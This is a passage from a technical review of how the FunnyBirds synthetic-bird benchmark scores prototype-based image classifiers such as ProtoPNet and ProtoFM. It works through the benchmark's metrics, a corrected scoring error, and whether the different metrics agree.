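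FunnyBirds makes this kind of overlap fairly easy. When one part is removed, the other four usually still identify the species. In a random draw, the chance that another species shares the same four parts is about 4% if the eyes are missing and 14% if the tail is missing. A perfect classifier could therefore give the same answer for most birds with or without the part. The importances measure how a particular network combines redundant evidence. It is reasonable to expect an explanation to capture this, but it is not a fixed property of the species.

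### From an explanation to a list of parts

A heatmap gives a number for every pixel, while ProtoPNet shows pairs of patches. To score both by the same rules, Hesse and colleagues translate each explanation into statements about bird parts, using two interface functions:

- PI gives every part an importance score.
- P gives the set of parts that the explanation treats as important.

For a heatmap, PI adds up the pixel values inside each part's outline, slightly enlarged to include the edges. P contains every part whose sum is at least t% of the heatmap's total.

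*Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) describes how both functions use the boxes that ProtoPNet draws for its prototypes. Every pixel in a prototype's box receives the prototype's similarity score multiplied by its weight for the species, and every pixel outside receives zero. The maps of all the species' prototypes are added together, and PI sums this combined map over the pixels of each part. P contains every part with at least t% of its area inside the boxes. Opłatek and colleagues object to the use of boxes, and this dispute matters for ProtoPNet's results.

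Suppose a species has two prototypes, each with a weight of 1. The first has a similarity of 3.93, and its box contains the whole beak, which covers 400 pixels. The second has a similarity of 3.04, and its box contains all 2,000 pixels of the wings, 240 of the tail's 600 pixels and 100 of the feet's 400. Neither box touches the eyes.

| Part | Calculation | PI | Area inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
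| Wings | 2,000 × 3.04 | 6,080 | 100% |
| Beak | 400 × 3.93 | 1,572 | 100% |
| Tail | 240 × 3.04 | 730 | 40% |
| Feet | 100 × 3.04 | 304 | 25% |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With t at 30%, P contains the wings, the beak and the tail. The beak has the better match, but the wings score almost four times as high because they are five times larger. The ranking therefore depends partly on part size. A user reading ProtoPNet's explanation would see the two similarity scores and might well conclude that the beak mattered more.

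Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single correct way to define these functions, since people also read the same explanation differently. They advise caution when comparing different types of explanation. The threshold t is less of a problem because the benchmark automatically chooses the value that best balances the completeness scores described next. Methods therefore don't lose points for a badly chosen threshold, but their completeness is measured under favourable conditions.

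### Completeness

Four protocols use P to test whether an explanation includes the parts that matter and leaves out those that don't. The bird from the last table is the example for all four. The model's logit for its species is 12, and P contains the beak, wings and tail.

The controlled synthetic data check (CSDC) compares P with the sets of parts that are sufficient to identify the species:

CSDC = average over images of maxᵢ ( |P ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ| )

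Each Sᵢ is one sufficient set, and the formula uses the set that P covers best. If the sufficient sets for this species are {wings, tail} and {beak, eyes, wings}, P contains all of the first set and the score is 1. An explanation with only the beak and wings would cover half of the first set and two thirds of the second, so the score would be 0.67.

A network that is almost always right must be using at least one sufficient set. Hesse and colleagues leave out misclassified images so that this reasoning holds. The check doesn't show which set the network used, though. If it recognised the bird by its beak, eyes and wings, an explanation based on the wings and tail would still get the highest score.

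The preservation check (PC) removes all the parts that are not in P and measures how often the prediction stays the same. The deletion check (DC) removes the parts that are in P and measures how often the prediction changes:

PC = share of images where the prediction for x′ equals the prediction for x

DC = share of images where the prediction for x″ differs from the prediction for x

Here x′ is the bird with only the parts in P, and x″ is the bird without them. In x′ the example bird keeps its wings and tail, which are enough to identify it, so a good network would still classify it correctly. In x″ it has only its eyes and feet, so the prediction should change.

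The network's prediction won't always change, even if the explanation is perfect. On average, about four other species share a given pair of eyes and feet. If the network chose at random among the species that still fit, it would pick the original one about a quarter of the time, and the explanation would lose a point by chance.

An explanation could do well on all three checks by marking everything in the image. Distractibility (D) counteracts this. The benchmark removes each bird part and each background object in turn, and counts it as unimportant if the logit falls by less than 5%. It then measures how much of this unimportant set U the explanation included:

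D = 1 − average over images of ( |P ∩ U| / |U| )

For the example bird, 5% of the logit is 0.6. Suppose that removing the feet does not change the logit, and removing three background objects lowers it by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The unimportant set contains the feet and the first two objects. P includes none of them, so D is 1. If P included the feet, D would be 0.67.

A wrongly marked bird part lowers D less in a cluttered scene because D also counts background objects. With ten unimportant objects behind the bird instead of two, wrongly marking the feet would lower D only to 0.91.

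The completeness score is the average of D and the mean of the other three:

completeness = ½ × ( (CSDC + PC + DC) / 3 + D )

An explanation that marked everything or nothing would get a completeness of about 0.50, so 0.5 is a poor result. Marking everything would bring the first three scores close to 1 and D to 0, while marking nothing would bring the first three close to 0 and D to 1. An explanation that outlined the whole bird and ignored the background would get about 0.83 for the example bird, without using any information about the network.

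### Correctness by single deletion

Single deletion (SD) tests whether the explanation ranks the parts in the right order. It compares PI with the drops in the logit after each part is removed, using the Spearman rank correlation ρ:

SD = ½ + (1/2N) Σₓ ρ( PI(x), drops(x) )

N is the number of images. For the example bird, suppose the logit falls by 4 without the beak, 3 without the wings, 2 without the tail, 1 without the eyes and 0 without the feet. Only the order of the claimed importances matters, so the numbers 4 to 0 can replace the PI scores from the earlier table.

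| Part | True drop | Claimed importance | True rank | Claimed rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wings | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Eyes | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Feet | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With five parts, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

and the bird contributes ½ + 0.8/2 = 0.9 to the score.

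The formula converts a correlation between −1 and 1 into a score between 0 and 1, so 0.5 means no correlation. A score of 0.6 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.2, not to 60% correct. Random rankings for 500 birds would average 0.5, give or take about 0.01. The best single-deletion score among the 24 combinations of network and explanation method that Hesse and colleagues tested was 0.79, an average correlation of 0.58.

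Ranks make it easier to compare networks because they don't depend on the size of the output. One network may produce logits ten times as large as another's, which makes its drops larger too, but doesn't affect the order of the parts. Hesse and colleagues emphasise this in their 2024 paper, because older tests that delete more and more pixels do depend on the size of the output and so can't fairly compare different networks.

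The disadvantage is that small differences count as much as large ones. If a network relied entirely on the beak, the other four drops would be close to zero and their order would be mostly noise. An explanation that correctly put the beak first and ranked the others at random would score only 0.75 on average. A low score can therefore result from a network that uses few parts as well as from a bad explanation.

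### Contrastivity by target sensitivity

Target sensitivity (TS) tests whether an explanation depends on the species it is explaining. An explanation of why a bird might be a given species should point to the parts the bird shares with that species. The test uses two species that each share exactly two parts with the bird in the image, and the two pairs have no part in common.

Suppose that A shares the beak and wings with the example bird, and B shares the tail and feet. The network produces one explanation for A and another for B. The benchmark adds up the claimed importance of each pair of parts in both explanations and checks two conditions:

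- The beak and wings should be more important in the explanation for A than in the one for B.
- The tail and feet should be more important in the explanation for B than in the one for A.

Each condition that holds is worth half a point:

TS = (1/2N) Σₓ ( [PI_A(x, A) > PI_A(x, B)] + [PI_B(x, A) < PI_B(x, B)] )

PI_A(x, B) is the summed importance of the parts shared with A in the explanation for B, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false. If the importances of the beak and wings total 5 in the explanation for A and 3 in the one for B, the first condition holds. If those of the tail and feet total 2 for A and 1 for B, the second condition fails, and the bird scores 0.5. Random importances would also score 0.5 on average. An explanation identical for every species would score 0, because both conditions require a strict difference.

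The test makes sense only if the network itself distinguishes between the pairs, so Hesse and colleagues keep an image only if removing the parts shared with A lowers A's logit more than removing the parts shared with B does, and the reverse is true for B's logit.

### Background independence and the mean score

Two further measurements describe the network instead of the explanation. One is ordinary accuracy, since a network that is too simple to solve the task might still be easy to explain. The other is background independence (BI), the share of background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%:

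BI = (1/NB) Σₓ Σ_b [ f(x) − f(x without b) < 0.05 |f(x)| ]

Here b runs over the background objects in an image, and B is their average number per image. The example bird's image has three background objects, with drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Two are below 0.6, so BI is 0.67. Hesse and colleagues included this measurement to detect networks that respond to the entire image. An explanation of such a network could get good scores by highlighting everything.

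The mean explainability score, mX, is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. Accuracy and background independence are reported alongside mX but don't affect it. Because completeness is itself an average, the protocols have very different weights in mX.

| Protocol | Interface function | Weight in mX | Example bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | P | 1/18 | 1 |
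| Preservation check | P | 1/18 | 1 |
| Deletion check | P | 1/18 | 1 |
| Distractibility | P | 1/6 | 1 |
| Single deletion | PI | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| Target sensitivity | PI | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Background independence | none | 0 | 0.67 |

If the deletion check succeeds, the example bird's mX is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.8. Target sensitivity counts six times as much toward mX as the preservation check, although Hesse and colleagues give no argument that it is six times as important.

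An explanation with random importances that marked everything or nothing would get an mX of about 0.5, so 0.5 is a better reference point than zero. LIME is an exception. It only marks regions as important or unimportant, so it has no PI, and the benchmark gives it 0 for both correctness and contrastivity. Its mX on one network was 0.30 despite a completeness of 0.91. This low score reflects missing information more than wrong information. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods, and the individual scores are more useful.

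The FunnyBirds paper also reports how much the results vary. Retraining three networks changed mX by at most 0.039, and using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed it by at most 0.009. The individual protocols varied more, with the preservation check differing by up to 0.12 between training runs and by up to 0.106 between test sets. These checks covered only two heatmap methods, so the variation for prototype networks could be larger.

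### Properties the benchmark leaves out

The framework measures three of the twelve Co-12 properties. Hesse and colleagues chose these three because they are popular in earlier work, can be measured automatically and suit the dataset. In a separate analysis, the researchers test a fourth property, coherence, by checking whether ProtoPNet's matched patches contain the same part.

FunnyBirds leaves out consistency, composition, confidence, context and controllability because other researchers had paid them little attention. This is a weak reason, since a new benchmark can measure what others have neglected. Nauta and Seifert identified consistency between training runs as one gap in the evaluation of part-prototype networks, and testing it would require little more than training each network several times.

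The reasons for omitting compactness and covariate complexity are stronger, because both depend on human perception. For example, a heatmap takes up far more computer memory than a short formula, but most people find the heatmap easier to understand, so an automatic measure of size would not reflect how easy an explanation is to understand.

Earlier work gave moderate attention to continuity, the property that the stability score tests on photographs. Hesse and colleagues argue that continuity depends mostly on the network, not the explanation. They add that FunnyBirds could measure it by rendering the same bird from a slightly different angle or in different light and comparing the part importances. They say this would be a more natural test than adding noise to a photograph, but they left it for future work.

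The larger omission is realism. Hesse and colleagues say that their birds don't fully represent natural images and recommend using the benchmark together with tests on photographs. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which describes a similar dataset of artificial lung nodules, cautions that its results do not transfer directly to real data at the level of medical meaning. In FunnyBirds, every part has a sharp outline and at most nine variants, whereas the clay-coloured and Brewer's sparrows differ in details that have no outline. This makes FunnyBirds an easier test, and a method that succeeds on it may still fail on real sparrows.

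## What FunnyBirds found about prototype networks

ProtoPNet ranked near last in the first FunnyBirds results, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023. Two of its worst scores came from a mistake in the benchmark's code, and the corrected scores support a much milder criticism.

### The scores published in 2023

On a ResNet-50 backbone, ProtoPNet scored 0.94 for accuracy, 0.75 for completeness, 0.24 for correctness and 0.46 for contrastivity, which gave an mX of 0.48. Of the 24 combinations of network and explanation method, only those with LIME had a lower mX, because LIME received automatic zeros. ProtoPNet was also the least accurate network in the table, while the same backbone without prototypes classified nearly every test bird correctly.

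BagNet had the highest mX, at 0.90. It scores patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up the results, so a map of the patch scores almost fully describes its calculation. PixPNet also restricts its prototypes to small patches.

ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 was the strangest result. By the single-deletion formula, it means an average rank correlation of 2 × 0.24 − 1 = −0.52. If the parts of a bird matter in the order beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, an explanation that ranks them tail, eyes, feet, beak, wings has a similar correlation of −0.5, because it puts the two most important parts last.

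Hesse and colleagues attributed the low scores to poor localisation and to earlier findings that ProtoPNet's similarities don't make sense to people. But an explanation that pointed at random places would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.24 means the order is systematically wrong.

Two possible causes turned out not to be the main one. The interface function's bias towards large parts could have this effect if the network relied mostly on beaks and eyes, and negative weights between prototypes and their own species could also have it.

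### The mistake in the code

Opłatek and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper before the code for the ProtoPNet experiment was public, so they rebuilt the experiment from its description and trained their own networks. When the original code and network were released, they found what they call a critical error, reported it to the FunnyBirds developers and published corrected scores in an erratum. The table also includes their alternative to boxes, which bases the explanation on similarity maps. The completeness and mX values in the last two columns follow from the benchmark's formulas.

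| Score | Boxes, as published | Boxes, corrected | Similarity maps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Correctness | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| mX | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

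The erratum doesn't describe the error, but it may have been a reversed sign in the importance scores. Correctness and contrastivity depend on these scores, and both corrected values are close to one minus the published ones (1 − 0.24 = 0.76 and 1 − 0.46 = 0.54), which is what a reversed sign would produce. The completeness results barely changed, because with boxes they depend only on which parts the boxes cover.

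The claim that ProtoPNet ranks parts nearly backwards is therefore wrong. Its corrected score of 0.75 for correctness would tie for fourth place among the 24 combinations. Its mX of 0.69 equals that of Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, on the same backbone.

Contrastivity remains a weakness. A score of 0.56 is hardly better than chance, and only one of the other methods that produce class-specific part importances did worse. ProtoPNet's design may explain this. The explanation for species A uses A's ten prototypes, and each has a best match somewhere in the image even if the bird lacks the part. A's tail prototype will probably match the bird's tail best, so the explanation gives importance to a tail that A doesn't have. Explanations for different species will therefore look alike unless the similarity is much lower for the wrong tail.

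*SIC* (2025), which introduces a classifier that compares an image with representative training examples, still lists the old correctness score of 0.24 for ProtoPNet, against 0.72 for its own classifier. SIC also scored 0.97 for completeness and 0.95 for contrastivity, which brings its mX to 0.88, so it would still be well ahead of ProtoPNet after the correction.

At least one heatmap method, RISE, does not seem to have had the same problem. RISE builds its heatmap by hiding random areas of the image, and *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) reproduced its published correctness scores to within 0.005 on all three backbones.

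### A check of 1,000 patches

Hesse and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet's patches directly, by checking whether the marked patch in a test image shares at least one type of part with the prototype's own patch. This check doesn't use importance scores, so the error probably didn't affect it.

Of 1,000 test patches, 51% shared a part with their prototype. Another 26.3% touched no part, and 18.5% covered at least four of the bird's five parts.

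The 510 matches are less impressive than they look. A patch that covers four or five parts will share a part with almost any prototype patch that contains one. If all 185 of these large patches counted as matches, they would make up more than a third of the 510, and only 325 of the 552 patches that touched one to three parts (59%) would have matched.

The 263 patches without a part may be on the background or on the bird's body, which is the same in every species. A match at a cell over the body could still be informative, because the cell's receptive field also includes the wings and tail, but the box would be in the wrong place.

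Hesse and colleagues assume that a beak and a wing don't look alike to people. They call this assumption debatable for real photographs but reasonable for these birds, whose parts have distinct shapes. If it holds, about half of ProtoPNet's comparisons on this dataset can't be meaningful to a user.

### Boxes or similarity maps

The large patches support one of Opłatek and colleagues' main points, that boxes are too coarse. In one example, a prototype's box covers almost the whole bird, so the interface function gives the eyes an importance of 333, while the similarity map gives them 0. They also object that Hesse and colleagues scored heatmap methods by their heatmaps but ProtoPNet by its boxes, although ProtoPNet has a comparable map.

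FunnyBirds multiplies each prototype's similarity map by that prototype's weight for the species, adds the maps together and scores the combined map like any other heatmap.

In the original paper, correctness rose from 0.24 with boxes to 0.73 with maps, and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.50, while three of the four completeness checks fell sharply. Opłatek and colleagues argued that the boxes had marked too many parts, which inflated the completeness scores. The comparison was weak because the box scores came from Hesse and colleagues' network and the map scores from Opłatek and colleagues' own.

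The erratum applies both drawings to the same network. Opłatek and colleagues maintain that their conclusions hold. Correctness, contrastivity and distractibility are still higher with maps, and the other three checks are still lower, but the sizes of these differences have changed a lot. Correctness rises from 0.24 to 0.83 in total, with 0.51 of the rise due to fixing the code and only 0.08 due to changing the drawing. Overall completeness is practically the same.

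The maps also gave very different results on the two sets of networks. The preservation check was 0.84 on the published network but averaged 0.40 on Opłatek and colleagues' own networks. Distractibility was 0.61 on the published network and 0.83 on their own. A stricter threshold t would produce this pattern, because it marks fewer parts. Differences in training could also contribute. A completeness score from one ProtoPNet is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

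### Does the better map show what the network used?

An explanation can rank the parts better without showing which pixels the network used. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest value in each similarity map, but the combined map includes all the values. Similarities are never negative, so the unused values add up. Suppose one cell of a 7 by 7 grid has a similarity of 3.93 and each of the other 48 has 0.41. The other cells add up to 19.7, so about 83% of the map's total comes from cells that had no effect on the score.

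A box uses only the highest value, which is the one the network used, but spreads it evenly over a rectangle that may be much too large. It therefore gives a better idea than the map of how much the match counted, but a worse idea of where the match is.

Part size also complicates the comparison, because both drawings favour large parts. If removing large parts also tends to lower the network's output more, both drawings will get some of the ranking right for a reason unrelated to the prototypes. Scoring a ranking based on area alone would be a useful control. Without it, it's hard to know how much of the 0.83 reflects what the prototypes matched.

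Both drawings also depend on enlarging the grid. Carmichael and colleagues found that an enlarged map can rank irrelevant pixels above the ones that matter, and the FunnyBirds result does not contradict this. Single deletion only tests whether the map ranks five parts in the right order, which even quite a blurred map can do. It does catch gross errors, though. If a cell over the wing mainly responded to the tail, the map would attribute the tail's influence to the wing, and removing the tail would expose the mistake.

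The gain may not extend to other backbones either. Opłatek and colleagues scored ProtoPNet's maps on three others, using their own networks and code.

| Backbone | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | mX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| VGG19 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet169 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

On VGG19 and DenseNet169, the maps ranked the parts no better than random. Opłatek and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in these results, with ResNet50 less accurate but easier to explain. The means calculated here with the benchmark's own formula don't support that, because VGG19 is more accurate than ResNet50 and also has a slightly higher mX. ResNet50 leads on correctness and VGG19 on contrastivity. Three backbones are also too few to establish a trade-off.

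Maps are still better for comparing ProtoPNet with heatmap methods, because both are then scored in the same format. An evaluation of what users receive should instead use the format they see. If an application shows boxes, the relevant score is 0.75 rather than the 0.83 for maps.

### Newer networks on FunnyBirds

ProtoPNet was the only prototype network in the 2023 benchmark. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) scored four newer ones in *Tell me why*: PIP-Net and ProtoViT, both mentioned above; ST-ProtoPNet, which learns some prototypes close to the boundary between species and others far from it; and their own network, ProtoFM.

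ProtoFM uses a vision foundation model (DINOv2 in the main version), a large network trained on a huge general collection of images, and leaves it unchanged. Turbé and colleagues train only about a million additional parameters, which divide each position in the image among a set of prototypes. A prototype's presence in the image is the average of its k highest similarities. Its contribution to a class is that presence multiplied by a non-negative weight, and the class score is the sum of the contributions.

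The interface function shares out each contribution over the image:

importance of position i = Σₙ cₙ × Aᵢₙ / Σⱼ Aⱼₙ

Here cₙ is the contribution of prototype n to the class, and Aᵢₙ is the share of position i that belongs to prototype n. If a prototype contributes 3 points and half of its total share lies on the beak, the beak receives 1.5 points from it. The importances of all positions add up to the class score, unlike in Opłatek and colleagues' combined map. But only the k best positions determine a prototype's presence, and the formula also assigns importance to other positions, so the same objection applies in a weaker form.

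| Network | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | mX by the 2023 formula | Mean of five scores | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 6 |
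| BagNet (2023) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 | – |

Turbé and colleagues report an mX of 0.92 for ProtoFM and say it beats all 24 combinations from 2023. Their figures match an average of five scores, the usual three plus accuracy and background independence. Those last two are close to 1 for every network here, so including them raises every result. By the 2023 formula, ProtoFM's mX is 0.88, just below BagNet's 0.90, and BagNet is also ahead when the average of five is used for both. ProtoFM is still the best prototype network by a wide margin.

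On correctness, however, none of the four reaches the 0.83 that the original ProtoPNet scored with maps after the correction. The comparison isn't fair because the interface functions differ, but the newer designs have not clearly improved on the oldest one at ranking parts. The most accurate of them, ST-ProtoPNet, ranks parts almost at random.

PIP-Net scored exactly zero on contrastivity, and Turbé and colleagues conclude that its prototypes often fail to highlight the features that distinguish the classes. However, poorly placed importances would usually score near 0.5. The test gives no credit for ties, so a zero suggests that PIP-Net's explanations for the two comparison species gave the shared parts equal importance, perhaps none. That could easily happen with only two prototypes per prediction, if neither has a weight for the comparison species. PIP-Net's limitation would then be that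 it offers no explanation for the alternative species, rather than that it highlights the wrong parts. Its low scores on the preservation and deletion checks (0.22 and 0.21) and its high distractibility score (0.93) are also consistent with explanations that highlight very little.

ProtoViT has the opposite problem. With 504 prototypes per prediction, it marks nearly everything, so it scores at least 0.93 on the three checks for missing parts but only 0.40 on distractibility.

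### Consistency, stability and the score sheet

Turbé and colleagues adapted the consistency and stability scores to FunnyBirds, where the exact outline of each part is known. They count a prototype as marking a part if, for any position inside the outline, the prototype's share of that position multiplied by its contribution to the class is above 0.1. This replaces Huang and colleagues' check for a keypoint in a box. The rest of the method is the same, except that it uses five parts instead of 15.

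The consistency scores were 1.00 for PIP-Net, 0.65 for ProtoFM, 0.55 for ST-ProtoPNet and 0.00 for ProtoViT. Stability was between 0.98 and 1.00 for all four, too similar to distinguish them.

The 0.1 cut-off may explain ProtoViT's consistency score of 0.00. A share can't exceed 1, so a prototype that contributes less than 0.1 to the class score can never count as marking a part. If a class score of 20 were split evenly among 504 prototypes, each would contribute 0.04, and every row would be empty. Empty rows fail the consistency test but pass the stability test, which fits ProtoViT's scores of 0.00 and 0.98. Turbé and colleagues report that its prototypes move between bird parts, which may be true, but empty rows would give the same consistency score even if they didn't.

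They also tried removing parts of ProtoFM's training. Without the loss that ties prototypes to the foundation model's own features, consistency fell from 0.65 to 0.37, while mX, FunnyBirds' main score, fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The main score therefore barely reflects whether a prototype keeps to one part. Michalski and colleagues' pattern purity, which also uses the FunnyBirds outlines, measures this more directly.

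A further score concerns the page a user reads. Networks of this kind usually show three or four prototypes as the explanation, and Turbé and colleagues say these often account for less than half of the prediction. They propose printing the "score explained by composition" on every such page:

score explained by composition = total contribution of the prototypes shown / class score

Suppose six prototypes contribute 4, 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points. Showing the first four explains 10.5 of the 12 points, or 88%. With 504 prototypes, showing four would explain only 40/540, or 7%, even if each of the four counted ten times as much as each of the others.

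This measure takes little computation and is easy to understand, and it would have exposed ProtoViT's problem without any synthetic data. It works best in a network like ProtoFM, whose contributions are never negative. If some prototypes lower the class score, the ones shown could account for more than 100% of it. The measure also uses each contribution without checking it, so it can't detect a prototype whose marked region is wrong.

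In 2026, Janusz and colleagues added ProtoQuant to the prototype networks with FunnyBirds scores.

### Other datasets with planted evidence

Besides FunnyBirds, there are other datasets in which the designer knows what a prototype network should find. They are smaller, and researchers have mostly judged the results by looking at the prototypes.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) used images of simple three-dimensional shapes. In the first version, each of three classes had three shapes, some shared with other classes. An ideal network would learn one prototype per shape, but ProtoPNet learned the same prototypes repeatedly.

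The second version had only two shapes per class and no overlap between classes. Prototypes of the background disappeared, but many prototypes still covered mixtures of shapes. One showed part of the edges of a cube, and the network matched it to a sphere in a test image. There were only six shapes to learn, so the difficulty of the task probably doesn't explain this. However, a network doesn't need to learn each shape separately to tell three classes apart, so the result may reflect the classification objective more than the limits of what the architecture can represent.

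*ProteinPNet* (2025) adapts prototype networks to maps of proteins in tissue. Its synthetic test has two classes, with patterns that define a class and neutral patterns that appear in both. The network learned prototypes specific to each class, but one included a neutral pattern lying over the defining one. For the class that lacked the defining pattern, the network focused on white space.

Using white space makes sense computationally, because when one class differs from another only in lacking something, no patch can show the difference, and an empty area is the nearest substitute. A user who saw a white patch given as the reason for a diagnosis would probably not guess this. The problem can't show up in FunnyBirds, because every species is defined by the parts it has.

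Nauta and colleagues motivated PIP-Net with a clip-art task, involving a sun and a dog, that is built on an even simpler rule. Nauta and Seifert listed more complex datasets that researchers could use in the same way. FunnyBirds largely avoids the problem they describe with deleting parts that occur more than once, because it treats both wings, both eyes and both feet as one part each.

### From rendered birds to photographs

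Hesse and colleagues wrote that their findings "appear to translate well to real data" because they agreed with earlier work. One of the results they said earlier findings could explain was ProtoPNet's low correctness, which was actually caused by a coding error. The agreement may have made the error harder to notice, since people expected ProtoPNet to score badly. The check of 1,000 patches is better support because it doesn't appear to depend on the faulty code.

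Absolute scores on FunnyBirds don't carry over to CUB. PIP-Net's consistency was 1.00 on FunnyBirds, but Carretero and colleagues list it at 49.8% on CUB. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since the FunnyBirds version uses outlines of five parts and the CUB version uses keypoints of 15. The rest is probably because the parts of FunnyBirds vary less. A tail has one of nine shapes, so a prototype that has learned one shape will match it in any pose.

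The networks' ranking on FunnyBirds might carry over to CUB even if their scores don't, but testing this would require training the same designs on both datasets and using the same interface function. The closest thing to a test is Turbé and colleagues' evaluation of ProtoFM on CUB photographs. For each of its 77 prototypes, they took 50 random images in which the prototype had contributed to the prediction and had the dominant concept identified by eye. On average, 86% of a prototype's images showed the same concept, and 17 prototypes were perfectly consistent. This broadly agrees with ProtoFM's respectable consistency on FunnyBirds, but the 86% is an average share, not the proportion of prototypes that pass a threshold, and no other network was evaluated this way.

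On CUB, one of ProtoFM's prototypes responded mostly to people in the photographs, and another to printed text such as a photographer's signature, which Turbé and colleagues flag as a possible bias. FunnyBirds can't reveal this kind of bias because its backgrounds hold no clues to the species and so give a network no reason to rely on them. All the prototype networks scored 0.99 or 1.00 for background independence on FunnyBirds, but the same networks could learn to rely on the background in photographs, where some species usually appear over water or on a branch.

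Photographs also rarely differ by the clean removal of one part. A branch may hide half a wing, or the head may be in shadow. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* reports that KernelSHAP, a method that estimates importance by deleting regions and watching the output, did best on a benchmark that also deletes regions, but fell behind two other methods when the FunnyBirds parts were changed in two ways KernelSHAP wasn't designed around. This suggests that a prototype network that ranks parts correctly when they are completely removed may rank them differently when they are only partly hidden.

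## Whether the metrics agree with one another

If all the scores measured the same quality, they would rank networks in much the same order. The 2023 benchmark by Huang and colleagues allows a first check because it reports consistency and stability scores for five earlier networks on each of five backbones.

### Ranking networks by consistency and stability

The Spearman rank correlation, which FunnyBirds also uses, is 1 when two scores rank the networks in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Consistency and stability agree least on VGG19.

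| Network | Consistency | Rank | Stability | Rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 46.8 | 1 | 58.2 | 4 | 9 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 40.6 | 2 | 61.5 | 2 | 0 |
| ProtoPool | 36.2 | 3 | 62.7 | 1 | 4 |
| ProtoPNet | 31.6 | 4 | 60.4 | 3 | 1 |
| ProtoTree | 17.6 | 5 | 19.8 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3

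The next table repeats the calculation for every backbone, with and without ProtoTree.

| Backbone | Five networks | Without ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ResNet152 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| VGG19 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All five correlations in the first column are positive, but each is based on only five networks. Five networks can be ordered in 120 ways, and two unrelated scores would reach a correlation of at least 0.9 in 5 of those (4%) and at least 0.7 in 14 (12%). Repeating the comparison on five backbones adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same designs appear on each. ProtoTree also comes last on both scores on every backbone, which raises all five correlations.

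On every backbone, consistency ranks the five networks in the order shown for VGG19, so the variation in the correlations comes entirely from stability. TesNet has the highest stability on four backbones and the second lowest on VGG19, where the top four networks are within 4.5 points of one another. A consistency ranking from one backbone will probably hold on another, but a stability ranking may not.

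Across backbones within a single design, the correlation between the two scores ranges from −0.1 for ProtoPool to 0.9 for TesNet. A developer who changes the backbone to improve one score can't assume that the other will improve too.

Consistency and stability agree partly because both scores start from the same box and keypoints. Their correlation is 0.64 over the seven networks that Carretero and colleagues list, but the agreement weakens among the better networks, where the top three on consistency (LucidPPN, OPAL and PIP-Net) are in reverse order on stability. ProtoPShare has the lowest consistency of the seven (9.9) but higher stability (58.8) than ProtoPNet or ProtoPool.

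### Consistency against purity and locality

Purity and consistency both test whether a prototype keeps to one object part, so they should agree closely. Five networks have published values for both, though on different backbones. Purity ranks them, from best to worst, as PIP-Net, ProtoPNet, ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, and ProtoTree. Consistency ranks them as PIP-Net, ProtoPool, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, and ProtoPShare. The rank correlation is 0.5, and two unrelated scores would have a correlation at least this high 22% of the time.

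ProtoPShare's drop from third to last may be due to its shared prototypes. A shared prototype's ten best matches can all come from the species it suits, but consistency also depends on species it suits badly.

The misalignment results of Sacha and colleagues allow locality to be compared with consistency for four networks on ResNet34. The correlation with consistency is 0.4 for both location change and activation change, and 0.8 for rank change, where a positive value means agreement. TesNet is best on all four measures. ProtoPool is second on consistency but has the largest location change, so its prototypes keep to one object part more often than most, but image changes outside their boxes move the boxes furthest. With only four networks, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance one time in six.

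### Twenty-two measures on three networks

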